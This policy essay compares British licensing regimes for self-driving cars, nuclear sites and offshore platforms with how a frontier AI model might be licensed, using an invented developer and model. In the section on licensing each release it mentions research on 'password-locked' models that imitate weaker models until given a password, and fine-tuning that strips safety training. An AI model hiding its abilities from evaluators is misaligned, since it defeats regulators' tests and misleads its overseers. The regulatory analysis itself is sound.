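That comparison is easier to grasp than ALARP but hard to turn into a number. Suppose human drivers in a city injure one person per million miles, and drunk, speeding or distracted drivers cause a third of those injuries while driving few of the miles. Careful drivers would then injure about 0.67 people per million miles. A self-driving car with a rate of 0.8 would be safer than the average driver but still fail the standard. *Accelerating automated vehicles*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the government had yet to settle what "careful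 and competent" would mean in practice.

After authorisation, a company called the authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer or the software developer, must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the test. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that this company is primarily responsible for a driving offence that occurs while the car is driving itself. Regulators will monitor vehicles on the road, and the government will assess their overall performance every year.

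The Act clearly creates a permissioning regime, but it is less certain to be a safety case law in the full sense. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that designed much of the scheme, recommended in 2022 that applicants submit a safety case, and the government's voluntary code for road trials already calls for one. But the Act leaves the contents of an application to secondary legislation, so the duty to write a safety case depends on rules that ministers were still preparing.

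Those rules were delayed. The previous government had expected driverless cars in 2026, but its successor moved full implementation to the second half of 2027. Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect earlier, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The wider authorisation scheme was not yet in place in late 2026.

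### Laws that open an activity and laws that restrict one

| | Tall buildings | Spaceflight | Self-driving vehicles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier British disaster | Grenfell, 72 deaths | None | None | None on that scale |
| Existing approval system | Building control | Space licences since 1986 | Vehicle approval | None for models |
| Bounded product | One building | Specified launches | A vehicle with listed features | One model with many uses |
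| Domestic applicant | Building in England, owner sometimes abroad | Launches from Britain | Uses British roads | Mostly foreign developers |
| Industry demand | Some, after the fire | Strong | Strong | Some, but nobody needs a licence to trade |

The applicant's nationality matters less than the table might suggest. Hackitt found that offshore firms owned many towers, and the first company to attempt an orbital launch from Cornwall was American. British law could apply to them because the towers could not be moved out of England and the launch had to start in Britain. An AI developer, however, can train its model in California and serve British customers over the internet. Parliament could require it to have a licence to supply them, much as foreign carmakers need approval to sell cars in Britain, but the developer might then keep the model out of Britain.

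Industry demand differs more sharply. A launch company wanted a licence because it could not build a business in Britain without one. Uber was ready to put driverless cars on British roads as soon as the law allowed, according to *No Driverless Cars On The UK Roads Until 2027*, a summary of BBC reporting by the car dealer Eastern Western. AI developers already had British customers, so a licence would be a new restriction on a product they could already sell. A large company might still welcome a licence that kept smaller rivals out, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American senators in 2023 that governments should consider licensing the most powerful models.

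One explanation for the missing AI law is that Parliament readily requires permission when doing so opens up an activity, but much less readily when it restricts a lawful one. The vehicles law fits this well. Spaceflight fits a little less neatly, because British companies had needed licences for space activities since the Outer Space Act 1986, but they lacked workable rules for launch sites and launches in Britain. The nuclear licensing Act of 1959 also fits, since it cleared the way for commercial power stations.

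Many other laws restrict activities that were already lawful. Oil platforms operated lawfully before 1992, and so did towers before 2022. The new law on platforms followed 167 deaths, and the one on towers followed 72. Asbestos licensing fits this pattern less neatly, although asbestos had a long record of killing people by then. In this small set of examples, a restrictive law seems to need evidence of deaths, while a law that opens up an activity can pass without it.

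The explanation is incomplete. Driverless cars needed permission because earlier lawmakers assumed that every car would have a driver, while no older law blocked general-purpose AI models. Whether a new law opens an industry or restricts it therefore depends partly on what earlier Parliaments happened to write, and is weak evidence of which technology is more dangerous. The explanation also doesn't show why the spaceflight rules demand a safety case when a simpler permit could also have opened the industry. The example of Britain's older regimes explains that better.

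The effect of a delay on companies helps to explain which of them push for a law. When ministers put off the vehicle rules from 2026 to 2027, companies that wanted to run driverless taxis had to wait to enter the market, so they had reason to complain. AI developers could carry on selling their models when ministers put off an AI bill.

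## How a nuclear site licence and an offshore safety case work in law

Nuclear and offshore law both require operators to write a safety case and get permission. A nuclear operator needs a licence for its company and its site, which then obliges it to write safety cases, whereas an offshore operator needs the regulator to accept the safety case itself.

### The nuclear site licence

The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* forbids anyone to install or operate a nuclear reactor on a site without a licence. The ban also covers other plants that ministers list in regulations, such as factories that make reactor fuel. Anyone who breaks it in England or Wales can go to prison for up to two years. The ban does not cover reactors that power ships or submarines, and since September 2024 it has not covered fusion power plants.

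Only a corporate body can hold the licence, and it cannot transfer the licence, so a company that takes over a power station must apply for its own. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021) says that the new operator should keep most of the existing staff at first. If the operator plans a major reorganisation, ONR may ask to see the new management structure run alongside the old one for a while before granting the licence.

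The licence covers one site, marked on a map. It has no expiry date, but the operator needs a replacement licence to extend the boundary or add a type of plant that the current one does not cover. The operator can surrender the licence after closing the plant, but normally remains responsible for the site until ONR is satisfied that radiation there no longer endangers anyone, or until another company takes on a licence.

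The Act requires ONR to attach whatever licence conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and allows it to change them at any time. The duty to write a safety case is one of these conditions and is not mentioned in the Act's licensing provisions, so ONR could rewrite it without going back to Parliament. A fairly short licensing Act can therefore support a detailed safety case regime, if Parliament is willing to trust a regulator with so much discretion.

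### The licence conditions

ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out 36 standard conditions, which are almost identical at every site. Many require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for matters such as training or emergencies. ONR can ask to approve any part of these arrangements, and the licensee then needs ONR's approval to change that part.

Five conditions matter most for safety cases:

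- Safety documentation (condition 14): the licensee must have arrangements for writing and assessing safety cases at every stage from design to decommissioning.
- Periodic review (condition 15): the licensee must systematically reassess its safety cases, which in practice means a full review every ten years.
- Modifications (condition 22): the licensee must classify each change by its importance for safety and justify it in writing. ONR can require its own consent before the work starts or moves to another stage.
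- Operating rules (condition 23): the safety case must identify the limits within which the plant is safe, and the licensee must keep within them at all times.
- Shutdown (condition 31): ONR can order the licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process, which then needs ONR's consent to restart.

If someone working on the site breaches a condition, both that person and the company commit an offence.

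Other conditions cover how the company is managed. The company must have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including someone independent of its operations, and must tell ONR if it rejects the committee's advice. Before it cuts staff or reorganises a department in a way that might affect safety, it must assess the change much as it would a change to the plant. ONR can order it to halt the change.

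### Assessment and hold points

ONR's specialist inspectors read the safety cases. They use published assessment principles and more detailed technical guides to judge whether the company understands the hazards of its plant and can control them. For a new licence they also examine the site and the company's organisation. The chief nuclear inspector then convenes a panel to challenge their findings before deciding whether to grant the licence.

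The licence does not by itself allow the company to start building the parts of the plant that matter for nuclear safety. ONR divides the project with hold points, stages that the company cannot pass without permission. For a new power station they run roughly as follows:

| Stage | Main safety document | What ONR permits |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Site justification report, on matters such as geology, flooding and nearby population | Use of the site under licence |
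| Construction | Pre-construction safety report | First structural concrete for buildings that matter for nuclear safety |
| Commissioning | Pre-commissioning safety report | Bringing fuel to the site, then starting the first chain reaction |
| Operation | Pre-operational safety report, with the test results | Routine running |

After construction has begun, ONR rarely uses its formal powers to add hold points. More often, the company's own procedures require it to wait for ONR's agreement. ONR calls these "derived powers" and acknowledges that they have no statutory basis. A company that ignored them would still be taking a legal risk, because the licence obliges it to follow its own procedures. Much of the daily control over nuclear plants therefore comes from procedures the companies wrote themselves.

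A reactor designer can also ask ONR and the Environment Agency to assess a design before anyone has chosen a site. This generic design assessment is voluntary. If ONR is satisfied with the design, it can issue a design acceptance confirmation, valid for ten years unless significant new information emerges. The confirmation doesn't guarantee a licence, because ONR must still consider the site, the operator and any later changes to the design. But it means ONR doesn't have to repeat the same design assessment for every power station that uses the reactor.

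### The offshore safety case

Under the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, the duty holder is the operator for a platform that produces oil or gas, and the owner for any other installation, such as a mobile drilling rig. The company licensed to extract the oil or gas must make sure that any operator it appoints can do the job.

The operator of a new production platform must first send the regulator a design notification, early enough to act on any comments in both the design and the safety case. The regulator must reply, even if it has no comments. Before finishing the design, the operator must also set up a scheme for an independent verifier to examine every part whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. These parts can include computer programs.

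The safety case must then contain enough detail to demonstrate that:

- the company's management system will keep it within the law and control its contractors;
- it has arrangements for audits by people who are sufficiently independent of that system;
- it has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident;
- it has assessed how likely and how serious those accidents would be, and has taken or will take suitable measures against them.

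The regulations define a major accident broadly, to include fires, explosions, loss of control of a well, serious structural damage and failures of divers' life support. The term also covers any other event arising from work that kills or seriously injures at least five people.

The operator of a production platform must submit the safety case at least six months before production starts, and the owner of a drilling rig must do so at least three months before moving the rig into place. The regulator can shorten these periods, or ask for more information and changes. If the six months pass without a decision, the platform still cannot operate.

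Once the regulator accepts a safety case, the duty holder must follow the procedures in it that may affect safety or the environment. If it departs from them, it can defend itself in court by proving that following the procedure would have been worse for people's safety and that it had no time to revise the case. It must thoroughly review the whole case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary of the review within 28 days. The regulator can demand revisions at any time. If the revisions are not good enough, the regulator can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating.

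### A new pump in each system

Suppose a company wants to replace a pump with a more powerful one and raise the maximum pressure in the pipework from 80 to 90 bar.

Replacing a pump at a nuclear power station counts as a modification, even if the new pump is identical. The licensee first considers what could happen if it designed or installed the pump badly. If the consequences would be minor, it can usually approve the work itself. If the pump helps to cool the reactor, the licensee must show that the pipes and valves can withstand a pressure of 90 bar and that the plant would stay safe if the new pump failed.

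The old limit of 80 bar is probably an operating rule, so the licensee has to change that too. Under ONR guidance, inspectors should check how the licensee derived such limits and whether they reflect the assumptions in the safety case. If ONR had formally approved the old limit, the licensee would need ONR's approval to raise it. The licensee's own procedures would probably require ONR's agreement to the work as well. The licensee might install the pump, test it at 80 bar and wait at a hold point before going to 90. It would also have to rewrite its staff's operating instructions.

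On an oil platform, the operator first has to decide whether the change to its safety case is "material". The 2015 regulations don't define the term generally, but they specify that moving a production platform to a new location is always material and that work on a well never is (it needs a separate notification). Raising the pressure in a gas pipe would probably be material, because the safety case's fire and explosion estimates assumed 80 bar. The operator would refer the change to the verifier, mark the revisions in a copy of the safety case and send it to the regulator at least three months ahead. Until the regulator accepted the revisions, the operator would have to follow the old case's procedures. If the new pump did the same job at the same pressure, the operator could probably fit it without waiting for anyone.

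Both systems let the company judge first how much a change matters. Regulators then don't have to examine every replacement pump, but a company in a hurry may classify a serious change as minor. An inspector who checks the company's records can catch the mistake, though possibly not before the plant has restarted.

### What both systems take for granted

These procedures suit industries in which it is clear what the hazard is and which company is in charge of it. Anyone copying them for another technology would need to check whether the same was true there.

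Nuclear law depends heavily on place. ONR advises applicants to choose an obvious, permanent site boundary that preferably does not cross water or run through a building. The tunnels of a planned underground store for radioactive waste would extend beyond the land mapped at the surface, so ONR expects its licence to need a three-dimensional boundary. Offshore law allows more movement. A drilling rig can work at several wells under one safety case, but it must be physically present in waters where British law applies.

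In both industries, one company must also be in control, so the regulator always knows who can shut the plant down. A nuclear licensee should have effective day-to-day control of everything on its site, including the work of contractors and tenants, and ONR can stop it from leasing out land. The state's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority generally owns the 17 licensed sites it is responsible for, but separate companies run them and hold the licences. Offshore law makes it easier to change operators, because it treats whatever the old duty holder did under the regulations as done by the new one.

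An offshore operator can reasonably claim to have identified every major hazard because the industry has had decades of fires, blowouts and collapses to learn from. Familiar hazards can still combine unexpectedly, as they did on Piper Alpha. The regulations allow for some ignorance by requiring the duty holder to address only what it reasonably could when it submitted the case. But an operator would struggle to win acceptance for a case saying its platform might be dangerous in ways nobody could yet describe.

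Physical changes to a plant, such as a new pump, are usually easy to see, and an inspector can compare the plant with its drawings. Changes to software and staffing are harder to check this way. The law covers them too, but relies more on the company to report them.

Finally, inspectors can check sites in person. The 1974 Act lets them enter a workplace at any reasonable time, and ONR's inspectors have similar powers under the Energy Act 2013. ONR usually assigns an inspector to each new nuclear site during construction. Offshore inspectors have to fly to the platforms. The duty holder must keep a copy of the safety case on board, so inspectors can compare it with the plant.

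### Cost and the 2025 taskforce

Nuclear licensing and offshore safety cases require specialists at both the regulators and the companies. ONR employs several hundred people and recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. It also charges prospective applicants for advice, and HSE charges offshore companies for assessing their safety cases. Companies must also pay their own safety staff and verifiers, and a long assessment can leave an expensive plant idle.

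In February 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced a taskforce to review nuclear regulation. John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading, led it. World Nuclear News' *Taskforce calls for reforms to UK nuclear regulation* reports that he called the system "not fit for purpose" when the taskforce published its interim report in August.

In the final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, published in November, Fingleton (2025) wrote that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and that regulation was a central reason. A single defence project could face as many as six regulators, with none of them in charge. Regulators often made costly decisions that were out of proportion to the risk, partly because the system punished failure and had no way to reward success.

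The taskforce made 47 recommendations. It wanted the government, not individual regulators, to set the national standard for tolerable risk, and a new commission to have the final say on major nuclear decisions. Until the commission was set up, it wanted one regulator, normally ONR, to lead on each project. It also said safety cases should again become documents that operators use themselves, not "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

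That last criticism is plausible, since a company that writes mainly to satisfy an assessor may produce a document its own engineers never read. But a regulator that has to give permission still needs something to judge. The taskforce's main recommendations would not let anyone run a reactor without a licence.

It is hard to tell how much the safety case system itself adds to the cost of a reactor. The taskforce also blamed indecisive government departments and an industry with so little competition that it had little reason to cut costs. To encourage people to speak openly, the taskforce did not directly cite their responses or the evidence behind its case studies, so outsiders cannot easily check its claims about overcaution. But it praised the industry's safety record and the regulators' expertise, which makes its report harder to dismiss as simply an attack on regulation.

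ONR mostly agreed with the taskforce. In its reply to the interim report, ONR (2025), it pointed to the report's praise for its effectiveness and for the adaptability of goal-based rules. After the final report, Out-Law News quoted ONR as ready to remove "any unnecessary burden" while maintaining rigorous safety standards. In June 2026 its chief nuclear inspector, Mike Finnerty, told S&P Global that ONR had to modernise technically and culturally, and that there was "real urgency" for regulators to provide more certainty.

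The Chancellor accepted all the recommendations in principle at the November 2025 Budget, according to the UK government's full response. In March 2026 the government published a plan to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, although World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* says this depends on the timetable for legislation. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) describes its work that month, alongside the Environment Agency and the defence nuclear regulator, on becoming the default lead regulator.

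From 2025, ministers were promising to speed up one of Britain's oldest permissioning regimes, which probably made it harder to argue for a new one covering AI. The taskforce could not have influenced ministers' choices about AI in 2023 and 2024, because it did not yet exist. It mentioned AI mainly as a reason to build reactors faster, because new data centres would need the electricity.

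## What happens when installation licensing is applied to an AI model

Suppose an invented company, Fenwick AI, builds a frontier model called Heron. Half of Fenwick's researchers work in London and the rest in San Francisco. They train Heron for four months in a rented data centre in Texas. Fenwick then sells online access to Heron, which runs on computers that Fenwick controls. A year later, Fenwick publishes Heron's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download.

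An official who wanted to treat Heron like an oil platform or a reactor would have to ask six questions about it, and the answers change at each stage:

| Question | Training | Online service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the installation? | A data centre in Texas | Copies in several data centres | Any computer powerful enough |
| Who is the duty holder? | Fenwick | Fenwick, though customers build on Heron | Whoever runs a copy |
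| Where does the hazard arise? | In a file that someone could steal or misuse | Wherever customers use the answers | Anywhere |
| What are the operating limits? | Planned computing power and expected abilities | Filters and rules on access | None that Fenwick can enforce |
| What is a modification? | A change of data or method | An update, or a tool that a customer adds | Anything a user does to a copy |
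| How does it shut down? | Fenwick stops the run | Fenwick withdraws the service | Nobody can shut down every copy |

### Training in Texas

During training, Heron looks much like an installation. One company is in charge, the work happens in a building that an inspector could visit, and the cost makes it hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the comparison with nuclear power for these reasons. He writes that by 2030 the largest training run could need a data centre drawing five gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear power stations produce.

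The hazard is less like a reactor's because it lies in what Fenwick has at the end of the four months, which is in effect one computer file. The building in Texas is no more dangerous to its neighbours than any other data centre. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an American licensing scheme, points out that anyone who obtains a model's weights is in the same position as someone who trained it. A thief who copied Heron's file would have the same hazard elsewhere, and the building would be unchanged. In September 2024, according to Belfield, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

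Fenwick could still set sensible limits before starting the run. It could state how much computing power it planned to use and how well it expected Heron to do in tests at each stage, and stop if the results went far beyond that.

The main difficulty for a British regulator is that the data centre is abroad, for example in Texas. British copyright law may encourage companies to train models abroad. As Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) explain in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, companies probably could not legally copy protected works in Britain to train a model without each owner's permission. They could train it in a country that allowed the copying and then sell it in Britain.

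Duties on a foreign developer are much easier to enforce if the company has staff or assets in Britain, as some do. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British regulator could inspect its offices and question its managers even if it trained every model abroad.

### Selling access online

Once Heron is on sale, copies run on thousands of chips, and Fenwick can move them between countries as demand changes. A regulator would learn very little from licensing each building, because the same model would be running in all of them.

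Fenwick is still a plausible duty holder, since it controls every copy. Ritchie and colleagues argue that developers are better placed than their customers to judge what a model can do. Developers can also change its training data or teach it to refuse harmful requests, which customers usually can't do.

But customers can change what Heron can do without changing its weights. Suppose a letting agency connects Heron to its email and bank account to collect rents and pay plumbers. Heron can now move money, using software that Fenwick did not write and has never seen. A nuclear licensee is responsible for contractors on its site, but it chooses them and can remove them. Under the same rule, Fenwick would be responsible for thousands of customers it had never met.

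Unlike a pump, an AI model can become more capable when someone finds a better way to prompt it. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user tells a model to work through a problem in steps. Once researchers described the technique, it immediately improved the performance of every sufficiently capable model.

The offshore rule on material changes could handle some of this. In the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer leaves one margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and another for extra training that uses up to about a tenth of the computing power of the main training run. If the model exceeds either margin, the developer must write a new case. Fenwick would know when its own training had used up the margin, but would find it much harder to know what its customers had built.

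Operating limits are harder to set for a different reason. The crew of an oil platform can see when the pressure in a pipe passes 80 bar. Fenwick can block some requests and refuse some customers, but it can't list everything people will use Heron for. Heron might write a wedding speech and check a bridge design within the same minute. The Automated Vehicles Act avoids this problem because an authorisation names the self-driving features it covers.

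A safety case for such a product would have to argue about abilities instead of uses. Fenwick might try to show that Heron can't give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, whatever that person asks. Buhl and colleagues accept that a case can cover open-ended use by many people, so the lack of a list of uses doesn't rule one out. But it makes the argument much harder to prove, and the tests that would support it are still immature.

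Distance is also a problem. When an oil platform explodes, most of the people in danger are on or near it. But a user in Leeds might get Heron to write software that disables a hospital in Brazil, and no emergency plan for the data centre would help the patients. Licensing can cover distant dangers when their location is predictable. Launch companies, for example, have to estimate the danger to fishing boats far from the spaceport, which they can do because they know where the rocket is going.

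Fenwick can easily shut Heron down at this stage, because withdrawing it takes only minutes. But Ritchie and colleagues warn that much of the economy could come to depend on a handful of models, and they compare the developers to large banks, which regulators also supervise at source. A sudden withdrawal could then disrupt many businesses.

### Publishing the weights

After Fenwick publishes the weights, most of the licensing questions have no useful answer. People can run Heron on their own computers, without Fenwick's filters and without telling anyone. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. *Certified Safe* cites research in which fine-tuning efficiently undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had released for download.

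If a hobbyist in Cardiff fine-tuned Heron on chemistry papers, the offshore rules would make her the duty holder for her copy. The fine-tuning would probably count as a material change, so she would have to submit a revised safety case and wait for the regulator to accept it. Thousands of people might make similar changes every week. No regulator could read all their safety cases, and most of these people would never submit one. If the law exempted them, nobody would examine the altered models, and making Fenwick responsible for those models would give it duties it could not carry out.

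The power to stop operations fails too. *Certified Safe* recommends that a regulator be able to recall a model, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded one type of Boeing 737 in 2024. The FAA could do that because it knew which airlines had the aircraft. A regulator that revoked Fenwick's licence could make the company take down its download page, but existing copies would keep working.

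### What carries over from older licences

Governments license products that exist in many copies, as well as installations such as oil platforms and reactors. Ritchie and colleagues point to medicines, which a company must show to be sufficiently safe before selling them. Packets of pills end up in millions of homes, and any harm happens far from the factory, but nobody treats each packet as an installation. Aviation regulators approve the design of an aircraft, and that approval covers every plane built to the design. Downloadable weights are different because the person who downloads them can make more copies at almost no cost and turn them into something more dangerous.

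Other parts of nuclear and offshore law would transfer easily. Wherever the data centre is, a regulator could examine Fenwick's organisation much as ONR examines a nuclear licensee's. It could ask who can open the file holding the weights, whether Fenwick's staff know how to test for dangerous abilities, and whether anyone independent of the sales team can stop a release.

Hold points would carry over as well. A regulator could require Fenwick to get permission before training the model, before selling access to it and before publishing its weights. The last hold point matters most, because Fenwick can correct a mistake in its online service but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Installation licensing fits poorly after publication, which is a good reason for a strict check beforehand.

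Finally, the law could require a new assessment when Heron changed materially. Material changes might include long further training or a new feature that let the model operate a customer's computer. As with offshore installations, the company would be the first to judge whether a change was material.

### Three things a law could license

A law might license the developer, the computing site or the release.

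A licence for the developer would apply to Fenwick wherever it trained its models. It would let a regulator deal early with bad security and weak management, and with risky use of Heron by Fenwick's own staff before the model reached any customer. But a well-run company can still make a dangerous model, so the licence would also need conditions on individual models. It would not cover the hobbyist in Cardiff unless Parliament required anyone who altered a model to hold a licence.

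Licensing the computing site would be the closest match to nuclear law and is the best way to find training that a company wants to hide. Under Belfield's plan, companies would report large data centres, and auditors would later receive anonymous records of how much the chips were used. Auditors could also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with unreported training might not reply in time, which would alert the auditor without revealing anything about the work itself.

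Belfield adds that makers of AI chips are easier to watch than suppliers of nuclear equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each internationally controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He would therefore enforce the rules by denying advanced chips to developers that refuse oversight. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less useful if better methods reduced the need for computing power, or if companies learned to spread a training run over distant sites. A simpler objection for Britain is that a site licence would not cover Heron at all, because it was trained in Texas.

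A licence for each release would cover Heron when it reached British customers, wherever Fenwick had trained it. A regulator could also allow the online service but refuse to let Fenwick publish the weights. But the licence would come too late to prevent a theft during training, and it would not cover Fenwick's use of Heron inside the company. *Certified Safe* treats secret internal use as one of the hardest problems for any approval scheme, since a company could copy the model the day training ended and give it to its own engineers to use.

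The regulator would also need to know that the model it had tested was the one on sale. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut their emissions during official tests. AI researchers have shown that a model can similarly be "password-locked", so that it imitates a weaker model until it receives a password.

These gaps only partly overlap, so a serious law would probably combine at least two of the three. Britain would sensibly start with the developer and the release, and add rules for computing sites if companies began training frontier models here.

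### Deciding which models count

Any of these licences would need a rule for telling a frontier model from an ordinary one. The usual proposal is to count the computing operations used in training. *Certified Safe* sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which no known model had reached when the paper appeared in August 2024.

A fixed number goes out of date quickly. Two trends cited in *Certified Safe* show why:

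- Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over four years that is six halvings, so a developer needs one sixty-fourth as many operations.
- The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so after four years each operation costs a quarter as much.
- Together these cut the cost by a factor of 64 × 4 = 256. A model that cost $150 million would cost about $590,000.

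*Certified Safe* forecasts a similar figure, $1 million by 2028. The cheaper model could do everything the expensive one could, but it would need only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. Falling chip prices would also let many more companies afford a run of 10²⁶ operations. The regulator would want to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models and raise it to keep its workload manageable.

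Ritchie and colleagues suggest, as one option, a moving threshold that might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest one. Few companies would then need a licence. But if a model was dangerous when it required a licence, a newcomer could build an equally dangerous one without a licence a few years later. Ritchie and colleagues accept that regulators will also need other measures, such as a model's abilities or its number of users.

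### An approval scheme and a lighter alternative

*Certified Safe* describes what a full licensing law might look like. Its model is the process by which the FAA approves new types of aircraft, and its regulator would be a new American agency. For Heron, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Fenwick reports how much computing power it plans to use. If the figure is above the threshold, it needs approval to train.
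2. It applies with details of the design, the data, the security of the data centre and the abilities it expects Heron to have at each stage of training.
3. During training, the regulator compares test results with those predictions. If Heron already matched the best existing models a third of the way through, the regulator could order a pause.
4. While training continues, the two sides draw up the safety requirements for Heron and a plan of tests to show that it meets them.
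5. Fenwick runs the tests. The regulator, with full access to the model, repeats some of them and decides whether to approve it.
6. Approval comes with a document listing the conditions under which Fenwick may release Heron. Any other release is illegal.

After release, Fenwick would report incidents and notify the regulator before fine-tuning Heron to fix a safety problem. The regulator would inspect the company and could suspend or revoke its approval.

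The aircraft comparison works well up to release. Developers already design, build and test a model before they launch it, so the regulator's checks would fall between existing stages of work. The scheme also handles Heron's many uses well. If Heron failed a requirement for publication, Fenwick could seek approval for a narrower release, such as an online service with close monitoring, without changing the model.

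The comparison is weaker for writing the requirements. American aviation rules are very exact. For example, they require emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after a crash landing. Even so, the Airbus A380 needed 32 special conditions for features that the standard rules did not cover. Nobody has a comparable set of standard rules for AI models, so at first nearly every requirement would be a special condition. *Certified Safe* therefore suggests starting with broad principles and making them more precise with experience. The agency would need many experts for this work. For comparison, the FAA employs more than 1,400 people to certify aircraft.

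Ritchie and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose something lighter for Britain. An independent regulator would supervise the companies that develop the most advanced models, and it could take enforcement action against them. Companies would have three duties:

- They must not impose intolerable risks on society when they develop or release a model.
- They must protect their models from theft.
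- They must give relevant information to the regulator, to businesses that build on their models and to users.

This is goal-setting regulation in the British tradition. AISI would probably remain a separate source of expertise, much as the National Cyber Security Centre is, so that it could keep working closely with developers. Ritchie and colleagues want the rules to build on companies' existing promises and on European requirements. They worry that a company facing unfamiliar demands might leave Britain, which is a smaller market than the European Union.

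The proposal requires no licence or other advance approval, so it would not be a frontier AI licensing law. Fenwick could publish Heron's weights on its own judgement. If the regulator later found the risk intolerable, it could punish Fenwick but not recover the copies. The regulator might learn of the plan and step in beforehand, but the burden would be on it to act in time. This lighter approach is much easier to defend for an online service, which Fenwick can correct or withdraw.

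### Whether poor fit explains the missing law

The mismatch between models and installations explains why ministers could not simply add AI to the offshore regulations, but it is a weak explanation for the lack of any AI licensing law. The older approach fits training and online services reasonably well, and Britain licenses neither. Where it fits badly, a law could license something else. *Certified Safe* describes such a scheme in some detail. The scheme has serious unsolved problems, five of which the paper rates as deep, but none of those five is the lack of an installation. Two of them are how to specify what makes a model safe and how to prove that it is, and a regulator would face both even if Heron stayed in one building.

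Parliament could also have passed a short Act on frontier AI without settling the details, leaving them to ministers or a regulator as it did in the Acts on self-driving vehicles and nuclear sites.

Britain also lacks the lighter regulator that Ritchie and colleagues propose, which would not need an installation, a list of uses or a safety case. A law creating that regulator would largely avoid the poor fit between installation licensing and AI models. Parliament has not passed one, which suggests that poor fit is not the main obstacle.

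The best argument that poor fit explains the missing law is that a British licence could not stop a foreign company from publishing its model's weights online. The law would therefore improve safety less than the offshore regime does, and ministers could reasonably count that against it. But a licence would still be useful for Google DeepMind and for online services sold to British customers. Poor fit is therefore a better guide to what form a law might take than to why none exists. It suggests licensing the developer and requiring separate permission before each major release.

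## Whether a frontier AI safety case can yet be written and judged

A law that licensed each major release would need developers who could show that a model was safe and officials who could judge whether they had succeeded. In 2024, British researchers worked out in detail how a developer might show this for one kind of danger. By 2026, models had become much better at the relevant tasks, and there was more reason to doubt the tests.

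### British research since 2024

Safety cases for AI entered British policy as a research project. In 2024 AISI, the government institute that tests frontier models, announced in *Safety cases at AISI* that it would sketch cases for models more advanced than any that existed. It would focus on the risk that people might lose control of them. AISI admitted that nobody could yet write a full case for such models, because every known safety method rested on open scientific questions. It wanted to start anyway, to show researchers which questions to work on first. It was already working with two leading AI companies and several research groups.

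One of those groups was the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Buhl and colleagues worked. Their October 2024 paper explains how a company could use safety cases without any law. One team would write the case, another would look for flaws in it, and senior managers would then decide whether to start a training run or release a model. The paper advises companies to promise not to sell any future generation of models until its case has passed this internal review.

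Governments could use safety cases in several ways. A regulator with no power to stop a release could collect them to learn how the best companies manage risk. A regulator could also use them to check whether a company had met a legal safety duty, and could insist on approving them before release. After an accident, it could consult them to decide whether the company had been negligent. Only requiring approval before release would make a licensing law.

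Buhl and colleagues concede that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders would struggle to see whether regulators had been too lenient. But they think the method suits frontier AI, because developers know far more than regulators and only a handful of well-funded companies would have to comply.

AISI concentrated on helping companies, and its research did not oblige them to write safety cases. In February 2025 it presented safety cases as a way for developers to carry out their own safety frameworks. That spring and summer it published more work on safety cases, including an example about safeguards against misuse and a sketch about training models to have the right aims.

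### An argument that a model cannot do enough harm

The simplest safety argument for an AI model, called an inability argument, is that the model isn't capable of causing a disaster, even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets one out for cyberattacks. Four of its seven authors worked at AISI. Suppose Fenwick, the invented company from the previous section, followed the template before it sold access to its model Heron.

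Fenwick's top claim would be that Heron poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template gives no numerical threshold for "unacceptable". Buhl and colleagues had used one in ten million a year in their illustration, but Goemans and colleagues thought that tying test results to such a figure would imply precision that nobody had. An inspector would therefore have to judge Heron without the numerical limits that frame an ALARP decision.

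Fenwick would next divide cyberattacks into familiar kinds and new ones. It can't test Heron for attacks nobody has thought of, so it would instead plan to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case if one appeared, and withdraw Heron quickly in an emergency. This part of the case is weak because an attack might do its damage before anyone noticed, and Fenwick would lose a lot of money by withdrawing its product. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also object that the template moves straight from this claim to the evidence, with no argument to connect them. They are right that something is missing, since a plan for responding to an attack is no reason to think the attack won't happen.

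For familiar attacks, Fenwick would list threat scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with some technical knowledge but no training in security uses Heron to find and exploit a flaw in the software that runs a power grid. Fenwick would start with the easiest scenarios, assuming that a model that can't help with those can't help with harder ones. That assumption fails if Heron's abilities are uneven. The list may also have gaps, because governments keep some attack methods secret.

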